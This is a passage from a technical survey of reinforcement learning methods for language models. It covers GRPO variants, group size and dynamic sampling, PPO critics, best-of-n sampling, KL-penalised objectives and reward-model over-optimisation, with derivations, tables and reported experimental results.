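Another experiment used GRPO and GDPO to train DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model scored 29.8% on AIME problems, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO reduced the share of overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. In this test, GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused, but it didn't make the model better at AIME.

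Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, which might be expected to protect accuracy, had little effect with a 7-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, the division partly explains this. If all the answers in a group are equally correct, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. But the weights also had little effect under GDPO, which applies them after scaling each reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to keeping answers short being much easier than getting them right. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more answers then exceeded the length limit.

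### When the division helps

Wang and colleagues report the most striking result in favour of the division, although their own theory gives reasons to avoid it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. The two methods had the same best success rates on Sokoban (12.1%) and a set of mathematics questions (91.2%), and similar ones on an arithmetic game (95.7% with GRPO, 96.5% with Dr. GRPO). On FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%.

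Slipping makes the rewards noisy, so we would expect the opposite from the noise argument alone. The arcsine objective may explain the result, since it gives extra weight to questions with a low success rate, and an agent that gets nothing for a near miss may seldom succeed early in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length.

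Dividing by the spread therefore seems most useful when a program computes the scores reliably and either successes are rare or a large reward would otherwise outweigh a small one. When there are several rewards, the tool-calling results suggest that scaling each one separately works better. If a verifier only marks mathematics answers right or wrong, dividing often makes little difference.

With a reward model or a judge, the division is risky whenever the answers to a prompt are close in quality, which happens more often as a model's answers become more similar during training. The evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, so it is worth trying training both with and without the division. The case against the division is strongest for forecasting, because the derivations explain the overconfidence, it appeared in a toy model and in models with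 4 billion and 106 billion parameters, and removing the division did not measurably reduce accuracy.

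## How many answers to compare, and when a critic does better

With or without the division by the spread, right-or-wrong scores teach the model something only in *mixed* groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers is mixed with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
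|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% or 95% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% or 90% | 18.0% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 30% or 70% | 42.0% | 75.2% | 94.2% | 99.7% | >99.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, but Wu and colleagues argued that many small groups find at least as many successes with the same total number of answers. On a hard question, nearly every success lands in a mixed group even when groups are small, because the other answers almost certainly include a failure. The answers wasted in uniform groups, where all are right or all are wrong, are therefore mostly wrong ones, though the time spent generating them is also wasted.

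### Replacing uniform groups

DAPO uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards uniform groups and samples answers to more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Without this, the number of useful groups in a batch would shrink as the model mastered more of its training questions.

Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that discarded answers still use tokens. Suppose a batch needs 64 mixed groups of eight and every prompt has a success rate of 10%. Only 57% of groups will be mixed, so filling the batch takes about 900 answers instead of 512. At a success rate of 1%, it would take about 6,600.

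A sampler can raise the share of mixed groups on easy questions by making the model fail more often, so a high share isn't a good goal in itself. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard programming problems and limited the sampler to the most likely tokens at each step. Starting with 10 tokens and allowing more later beat staying at 10 in all three runs, by an estimated 1.8 points on average. The share of mixed groups didn't clearly explain the gain.

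Discarding data can also change what the model learns to do. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to methods that select prompts or answers by rules of thumb, in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*. The objection is a good one when a method skips prompts whose past answers taught the model little, because new answers might teach it more. It is much weaker against dynamic sampling, because a uniform group's scores add nothing to the update. If the replacement prompts are drawn at random from the same set, dynamic sampling divides the average update by the chance that a group is mixed. This makes the update larger but doesn't change its direction, apart from side effects of the drift penalty and of weighting by answer length.

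Zhu and colleagues propose a correction for rules that do skip useful data. They take the half of the prompts with the smallest average advantages in the previous round, skip each with a fixed probability, and give more weight to the ones they keep. If the probability is 50%, each kept prompt from that half counts twice as much as a prompt that could not be skipped. They do the same for individual answers with small advantages. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on MATH, they report that training was 2.37 times as fast as with GRPO and that accuracy over six benchmarks was 3.36 points higher. The correction is designed to preserve GRPO's average update, so it explains the speed better than the extra accuracy.

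### The claim that the advantage is biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that in mixed groups, the mean score is on average too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. Take a success rate of 10% and groups of four, without division by the spread:

| Right answers | Probability | Baseline | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
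| 0 | 65.61% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 29.16% | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 0 | – |

Averaged over all groups, the baseline is 0.10, as it should be. Averaged over the three mixed rows, it is

$$\frac{0.2916\times0.25+0.0486\times0.50+0.0036\times0.75}{0.3438}\approx 0.29$$

The bias therefore comes entirely from looking only at mixed groups. Yang and colleagues also state that the baseline is unbiased without that condition. The bias shrinks as groups grow, with the average baseline falling to about 0.18 with eight answers and 0.12 with sixteen. But the mean of a mixed group can never be below $1/G$. With eight answers, a question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets a baseline of at least 0.125, more than twelve times its true success rate, whenever its group is mixed.

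They also conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In the example, a correct answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.68, compared with 0.90 if the baseline were the true success rate. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from including the answer's own score in the group mean, which shrinks every prompt's update by a quarter in groups of four. Looking only at mixed groups mainly affects the average for wrong answers, which is −0.28 there, compared with −0.10 under the true baseline. This larger penalty makes up for the all-wrong groups, where wrong answers have an advantage of zero. Over all groups, wrong answers average −0.075, which is again three quarters of the value under the true baseline.

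Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove the problem. A lone correct answer among four gets +1.73, while the prompt's true mean and standard deviation would give it +3. The same ceiling stops small groups from giving very hard questions as much weight as large groups do.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting. It keeps a running estimate of the model's ability, based on its accuracy in each batch, and uses this to judge how hard each prompt is. It then increases the weight of advantages on hard prompts and reduces it on easy ones. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks when they add it to GRPO and its variants. Without division by the spread, the average update already points in the right direction, so the method is better understood as reweighting prompts than as removing a bias.

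### Larger groups or more prompts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem. For the same number of problems, 32 answers unsurprisingly worked best, since the model had eight times as many attempts to learn from as with 4. When they compared runs that used equal computation, fewer answers per problem worked better if computation was limited, and more answers worked better if it was plentiful. They therefore recommend choosing the number of answers to suit the available computation.

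More answers per prompt also make each batch larger, and the benefit could come from that alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent, separated the two in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, published in August. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,853 mathematics problems and compared runs with the same number of answers per update:

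- 128 prompts with 8 answers each, against 64 prompts with 16 each;
- 256 prompts with 8 answers each, against 128 prompts with 16 each.

In both pairs, accuracy rose along similar curves as the model trained on more answers, so the effective batch size depended on the total number of answers, not the number of prompts. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that groups of two can work nearly as well as groups of sixteen. However, the Tencent team tested only two group sizes, removed in advance the problems that the model always or never solved, and counted only the answers left after discarding uniform groups. Their comparison therefore leaves out most of the waste that larger groups are supposed to reduce.

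To find how large a batch can usefully be, they also varied the number of prompts from 64 to 4,096, with eight answers each, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Learning per answer stayed about the same up to 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 answers. Larger batches also used the hardware better, so reaching 77% on two years of AIME problems took 8.4 hours with 1,024 prompts and 11.9 hours with 128. With 2,048 or more prompts, the model needed 60% more answers and about 14 hours to reach the same score. Adjusting the learning rate cut training time with 256 prompts from 16.9 hours to 9.5.

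BroRL, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 512. According to Li and colleagues, this speeds up generation and makes it rarer for a group's answers to be all right or all wrong. For a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers rises from 15% to over 99%. Very large groups are therefore most useful when hard questions are scarce and a project can't move on to others.

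### What a critic does differently

A group tells the model how well it usually does on a prompt, but not where an answer went wrong. A critic estimates the expected reward at every point in the answer. Write $V_t$ for its estimate just before step $t$, and replace the estimate after the last step with the actual reward $r$. PPO usually combines these estimates by *generalized advantage estimation*, which with a single reward at the end and no discounting is

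$$A_t=\sum_{\ell\ge 0}\lambda^{\ell}\,(V_{t+\ell+1}-V_{t+\ell})$$

With $\lambda=0$, a step's advantage is the change in the critic's estimate, $V_{t+1}-V_t$. With $\lambda=1$, the sum simplifies to $r-V_t$, and the critic serves only as a baseline.

Suppose an agent deletes a file it needs and later fails the task. The deletion lowers the critic's estimate of success from 60% to 20%, so that step's advantage is −0.4 with $\lambda=0$ and −0.6 with $\lambda=1$. If the next step changes nothing, its advantage is 0 with $\lambda=0$ and −0.2 with $\lambda=1$. GRPO would give every step of the attempt the same negative advantage, including the sensible ones before the mistake.

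The drawback is that the critic's errors can bias the update when $\lambda$ is below 1, and sampling more attempts doesn't average them out. Relying on the critic's later estimates in place of the final reward is called *bootstrapping*.

### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

Comparisons between the two methods usually cover a single batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the reliance on the critic and the type of task across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

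Their explanation concerns the direction of the update, because common optimisers make the length of a step largely independent of the gradient's length. They describe each method by two numbers. *Alignment*, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 is perfect. The *noise scale*, $\nu$, is the variance of its gradient estimates relative to the squared length of their average. With a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

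$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. For illustration, suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=200$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, the cosine is 0.46 for PPO's update and 0.30 for GRPO's. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two cosines are equal at about 1,220 attempts. If PPO relies less on bootstrapping, its alignment improves and the crossover moves to a larger batch or disappears.

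The experiments covered three settings:

- **Control.** Small networks learned to swing up a pendulum or make a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, move forward, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. Each configuration had five random seeds.
- **Mathematics.** A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 10,000 problems, with three seeds.
- **Terminal tasks.** A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model worked in a command line for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with hidden tests of the result and a single seed.

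In the language-model settings, GRPO and PPO used the same number of attempts per update. GRPO sampled up to sixteen attempts per prompt, while PPO sampled one and so covered more prompts. PPO's critic also received information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution or the grading tests. The parameter $\alpha$ controlled bootstrapping. At the start of a long attempt, the actual outcome had a weight of almost zero with $\alpha=0.1$, 14% with $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% with $\alpha=1.5$.

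| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
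| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO did better than GRPO with small batches, by up to 5.9 points on terminal tasks. With 2,048 attempts, the three terminal results were within 0.6 points of each other, which Wei and colleagues count as a tie. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and matched the other two.

The effect of task length is clearer in the control tasks. In the pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 in the shortest episodes to 4,032 in the longest, where PPO with light bootstrapping still led at the largest batch size. The formula for the expected cosine closely matched direct measurements, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in the pendulum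 task.

A critic that predicted rewards better didn't necessarily produce a better model. In mathematics, the critic given the solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token, and the one without it explained 53%. Yet the models trained with these two critics differed by no more than 0.9 points on validation problems. In the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline worked about as well as light bootstrapping, so the benefit didn't depend on bootstrapping.

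Training a critic takes computation, but PPO with 128 terminal attempts per update roughly matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Preparing the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, which still puts PPO's total at less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less GPU time.

The terminal results are the least certain because each comes from one training run. The reported error margins come from testing the same model repeatedly, so they don't measure how much another run might differ. Wei and colleagues used only one starting model in each language-model setting, didn't vary the size of the critic, and stopped training after a fixed number of updates. They tested their account of alignment and noise against training outcomes only in the control tasks. The language-model results follow the same pattern, but terminal tasks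 differ from mathematics in many ways besides length.

### Why long tasks strain group baselines

When a whole attempt gets one reward, every action adds random variation to the gradient. Wei and colleagues show that an upper bound on the variance of the basic policy gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions. More attempts can average out this variation, but generating them takes a lot of compute. In the terminal experiments, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time, not counting the processors that ran the sandboxes. With real agents, tools and a judge model may also cost money.

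The Chinese developer Z.ai returned to a critic for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), describes a model for long tasks with a context of one million tokens. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team split individual attempts into pieces and could not easily average them, so it switched to PPO, whose critic evaluates each attempt individually.

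Attempts that are split into pieces can be hard to compare. One attempt might produce three pieces and another seven, and by the second piece the agents may have edited different files, so their scores are no longer for answers to the same prompt. A critic can estimate the chance of success from whatever the agent has done so far, without a matching piece from another attempt. Z.ai also changed GLM-5.2's architecture and context length, so the model is not a controlled test of this advantage.

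Other developers have described different methods. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax have all described group-based training for major models. Li and colleagues at Tencent used GRPO for the Qwen3 experiments, but PPO for an internal Hunyuan model trained on mathematics, science and logic. They trained that model's critic, which had the same active size, alone for 30 steps before updating the policy. Larger batches made the policy's gradients less noisy but hardly reduced the noise in the critic's, so the best batch size for one may not suit the other.

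Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics, but they note renewed interest since strong results against GRPO were reported for critic-based methods such as VAPO and SAO, with batches of 512 and 128. Wei and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a critic would help at those batch sizes, so the reported gains may not carry over to projects that can run thousands of attempts per update.

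## Best-of-n sampling and its relation to group training

*Best-of-n sampling* samples $n$ answers and returns the highest-scoring one, without training the model. We can calculate almost exactly how this changes the distribution of outputs, and the new distribution is close to the one that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is meant to produce.

### What picking the best does to the probabilities

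Suppose that no two answers ever get the same score. As in the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, $F(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. For a random answer, $F$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has $F$ below some value $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$. The derivative of $u^n$ is $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n turns the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into

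$$\pi_n(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; n\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

The selected answer beats a fresh draw from the same model with probability $n/(n+1)$. Each of the $n+1$ answers, counting the fresh draw, is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw wins with probability $1/(n+1)$.

The KL divergence from the original model is the average of $\log\big(nF^{n-1}\big)$ over the selected answers. The average of $\log F$ over those answers is $\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=-1/n$, which gives

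$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| | $n=4$ | $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating a fresh draw | 80% | 94.1% |
| KL divergence | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Change in probability, top answer | × 4 | × 16 |
| Change in probability, 90th percentile | × 2.9 | × 3.3 |
| Change in probability, median answer | × 0.5 | × 0.0005 |

With four samples, best-of-n sampling raises the probability of every answer above the 63rd percentile. With sixteen, it does so only for answers above the 83rd, and median answers are almost never selected. The divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so increasing it by one unit takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

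### When the formula overstates the drift

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers used it as if it were exact. The derivation above assumes that $F$ can take any value between 0 and 1, which requires that no single answer have a noticeable probability.

The counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-n}$. Even if it always returned the better one, the divergence would be only $\log 2\approx 0.69$. At $n=16$ the divergence is already about 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps growing with $n$. The win rate of $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound. Here the actual win rate levels off at 75%, because a fresh draw is the same good answer half the time and a tie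 counts as half a win.

If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the KL formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This bound is usually tiny for long answers. With sixteen samples and no answer more likely than one in a million, it is less than 0.0005. The error matters more for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

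A verifier has a similar effect even on long answers, because all the correct ones tie. If best-of-n picks at random among them, only the total probability of a correct answer changes. If that probability starts at 10%, sixteen samples raise it to 81.5%. The divergence is then 1.42, and it cannot exceed $\log 10\approx 2.30$ however many samples are drawn. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore made best-of-n look worse than it is for a given amount of drift.

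Best-of-n is a form of *rejection sampling*, which turns one distribution into another by discarding some of the draws. Another form keeps sampling until an answer passes a fixed threshold. If a share $w$ of answers pass, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, and the accepted answer beats a fresh draw with probability $1-w/2$. The distribution of accepted answers has a divergence of $\log(1/w)$ from the original model. Accepting the top 40% gives the same 80% win rate as best-of-4 with an average of 2.5 draws instead of four, but the divergence is 0.92 instead of 0.64.

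### The target of KL-penalised training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is the exponential reweighting that Yao and colleagues started from:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this back turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. With $\beta=0.5$, an answer that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$.

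Best-of-n also reweights the original model, but its factor $nF^{n-1}$ depends only on an answer's rank. Stretching or squeezing the scores without reordering them therefore doesn't affect best-of-n, though it does change the KL-penalised solution. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind point out in *BOND* that the two agree exactly for one particular reward, $r=\log F$, with $\beta=1/(n-1)$, because then $e^{r/\beta}=F^{n-1}$. (If the model can repeat answers, the reward needs a small correction.) Best-of-4 is thus the optimum for this reward with a penalty weight of 1/3, and best-of-16 with a weight of 1/15. The logarithm penalises bad answers especially heavily. Falling from the 20th percentile to the 10th lowers the reward by 0.69, while falling from the 90th to the 80th lowers it by 0.12.

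With ordinary rewards, best-of-n sampling only approximately matches the KL-constrained optimum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the match becomes close for long answers under two strong assumptions: every token is drawn independently from the same distribution, and an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. They allow a KL divergence of $\delta$ per token, or $m\delta$ for an answer of $m$ tokens, and set $n=e^{m\delta}$. As $m$ grows, the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the optimum, divided by $m$, goes to zero. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than $m$.

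The required $n$ is also enormous, about 22,000 for 100 tokens and $10^{43}$ for 1,000 tokens with $\delta=0.1$. Still, the two distributions can be close even when $n$ is far too small for the theorem to apply. When Yang and colleagues tried random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, with $n$ up to 1,000, the divergence between the two distributions never exceeded 0.01.

Real language models don't choose tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, October 2026) extends the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The extended theorem still requires the score to be a sum of local terms, so it covers a penalty for repeated words but not a check of whether a proof is valid.

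For right-or-wrong scores, we don't need a limit theorem. Both methods change only the total probability of a correct answer, so on any one prompt some $\beta$ reproduces best-of-n exactly. No single $\beta$ does so on every prompt, however. KL-penalised training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ everywhere. If that factor is 40, which corresponds to $\beta\approx0.27$, the results compare with best-of-16 as follows:

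| Success rate before | Best-of-16 | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| 50% | above 99.9% | 97.6% |

All these results compare targets, but a real training run may stop well short of its target. With a verifier and no KL penalty, GRPO's target is a correct answer every time.

### Same samples, different uses

In the group of eight answers with one correct, best-of-8 returns the correct answer and discards the other seven. This leaves the model unchanged, so if someone asks the question again, the model is as likely to get it wrong as before and needs eight more samples. GRPO updates the model using all eight answers, including the seven failures, and samples the next group from the updated model.

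Best-of-n sampling requires extra computation every time the model answers a question, while group training requires it only during training. Best-of-16 generates fifteen extra answers per question, so after about 67,000 questions it would have generated as many extra answers as a training run that samples a million, not counting the computation for the training updates.

Best-of-n also needs a scorer that works when a user asks a question. A verifier that compares answers with a known result is useful on training questions, but it can't choose an answer when the result is unknown. Best-of-n must then use a reward model or judge, which is less reliable.

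Best-of-n also has advantages over training. It works directly on the question at hand, whereas what the model learns in training has to carry over from old questions to new ones, and training may damage unrelated abilities. Best-of-n can also use more samples for important questions, and it doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

The largest difference is that training can be repeated. Picking the better of two answers, each already the better of two, is the same as picking the best of four. If each round of training perfectly copied the current model's best-of-2 distribution, ten rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 and twenty to best-of-1,048,576, with only two samples per prompt in each round.

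### Teaching a model its own best answers

Some methods try to train the model to match the best-of-n distribution. The simplest draws $n$ answers to each training prompt, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the model on it as if a person had written it. Dong and colleagues did this in 2023 under the name RAFT, and Meta used best-of-n answers in a similar way for Llama 2. This method is easy to implement, but it uses the other answers only to identify the best one.

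Training the model to imitate the winning answers minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)$, the *forward* divergence. This penalises the model for giving low probability to any answer that best-of-n would give, and tends to make it spread its probability over many answers. The *backward* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_n)$, penalises the model for giving answers that best-of-n would rarely give. This makes the model concentrate on a few good answers, and sometimes it concentrates on too few.

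Its gradient is a policy gradient with the log-quantile as the reward and a KL penalty, so minimising it is already a kind of reinforcement learning. The published methods differ in how they use these two divergences:

- **BoNBoN**, from Gui and colleagues (2024), imitates the best answers and adds DPO training on pairs of the best and the worst.
- **Variational best-of-n**, from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), minimises only the backward divergence.
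- **BOND**, from Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted average of the two and repeats the process from a moving starting point, the *anchor*.

The practical version of BOND, called J-BOND, always copies the best of two. Its anchor starts as a copy of the original model, and each training step goes like this:

1. For each prompt, sample one answer from the model in training and two from the anchor, and score all three.
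2. Take the better of the two anchor answers and compute the update that would make the model more likely to write it. This is the forward part.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of $-\log 16\approx-2.77$ if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is under the model than under the anchor, and optionally a baseline from the other answers in the batch. The result weights a policy-gradient update, which is the backward part.
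5. Average the two parts, add a further penalty for leaving the anchor if desired, and update the model.
6. Move the anchor's parameters a small fraction of the way toward the model's, such as 2%.

The reward approximates $\log F$, which is hard to estimate from two samples. An answer with quantile $F$ scores below both anchor answers with probability $(1-F)^2$. For a median answer this probability is one quarter, so the average reward is $-\tfrac14\log 16=-\log 2$, which equals $\log F$ exactly. At the 10th percentile, the average reward is −2.25 and $\log F$ is −2.30. At the 90th, they are −0.03 and −0.11, so good and excellent answers receive nearly the same average reward.

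In a summarisation test, training a model to copy best-of-4, 8 or 16 sampling from a fixed starting model soon stopped improving the score, whereas the repeated version kept improving it with only two or four answers at a time. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, at all four penalty strengths tested. REINFORCE used only two answers per prompt, so the result provides little evidence about larger groups. Google used J-BOND to train several public models, including Gemma 1.1.

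A newer method connects group training to best-of-n directly. Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO), which Zhang and Zhang (2026) introduced in October in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, starts from an adjusted reward:

$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

At the KL-penalised optimum, $R_i$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, which is the pairwise condition of Yao and colleagues in another form. Where they squared the violations, GGPO minimises

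$$\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_i e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)-\frac1G\sum_i R_i$$

When one of eight answers is correct and $\beta$ is very small, the answers' weights in the update are proportional to their scores minus the group mean, which is +7/8 for the correct answer and −1/8 for each of the others. If several answers are correct, those whose probability has grown least get the most weight.

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, one answer from the trained model can earn nearly as much reward on average as the best of $K$ answers from the initial model. The conditions include right-or-wrong rewards, accurate fitting in every round, and a $\beta$ that grows with the length of the answers. The guarantee doesn't cover their experiments, because those used $\beta=0.01$ and discarded uniform groups.

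Repeatedly replacing the reference model made a large difference in the experiments. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GGPO averaged 46.6% on five mathematics benchmarks when the current model replaced the reference every 160 updates, and 33.0% when the reference stayed fixed. GRPO reached 42.6% with a fixed reference, so some of GGPO's lead may come from the replacement.

### Selecting the scorer's errors

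A top score can reflect a good answer or a scoring mistake, and drawing more samples makes both easier to find. The best-known early treatment of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). As selection or training optimises more strongly for an imperfect reward model's score, true quality can rise at first and then fall, which is called *over-optimisation*.

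Suppose that 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the scorer ranks them perfectly. The remaining 1% are worthless but fool the scorer into giving them the top score. Best-of-n returns a good answer only if none of the $n$ samples is one of these, so the average quality is $0.99^n\times n/(n+1)$:

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
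| Chance of returning a worthless answer | 1% | 4% | 10% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| Average true quality | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Checking the scorer on ordinary answers might not reveal it either, since it scores 99% of them correctly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this trade-off into a general bound. They measure *regret*, the amount by which the average true quality falls short of some better policy's. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

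$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers, and $C$ measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the model. If that policy picks at random from the top 10% of answers, $C$ is 10. The first term is the risk of never sampling a good enough answer. The second term comes from selection, which can make an answer up to $n$ times as likely. If the scorer's errors fall on rare answers, selection can therefore raise the mean squared error from $\varepsilon^2$ to as much as $n\varepsilon^2$.

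With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms are 1 and 0.03 at $n=10$, 0.1 and 0.1 at $n=100$, and 0.001 and 1 at $n=10{,}000$. The best $n$ is on the order of $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so cutting the scorer's error to an eighth makes the best $n$ about four times as large. In practice, nobody knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$ for a given question, so the best $n$ is hard to choose in advance.

Huang and colleagues also proved that the damage is real for some combinations of model and scorer, and that even the best $n$ can leave more regret than necessary. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples answers with probability proportional to

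$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no answer can become more than about eleven times as likely. The worthless 1% would therefore make up at most about 11% of the output, however many samples were available. Someone still has to choose $\beta$.

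On GSM8K, the accuracy of answers chosen by best-of-n with a public reward model first rose and then fell as $n$ grew. The pessimistic method avoided the decline. Best-of-n looks better when judged by how often its answers win comparisons instead of by their average quality. By that measure, it is optimal up to a constant factor, according to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026).

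Training carries the same danger, even when $n$ is small. If each round acts like another best-of-2 selection, a long run can go far past the point where more selection helps. A KL penalty limits this, but Huang and colleagues note that it can fail to achieve the best possible guarantee, whatever its weight.

### Drawing programs: how many samples is training worth?

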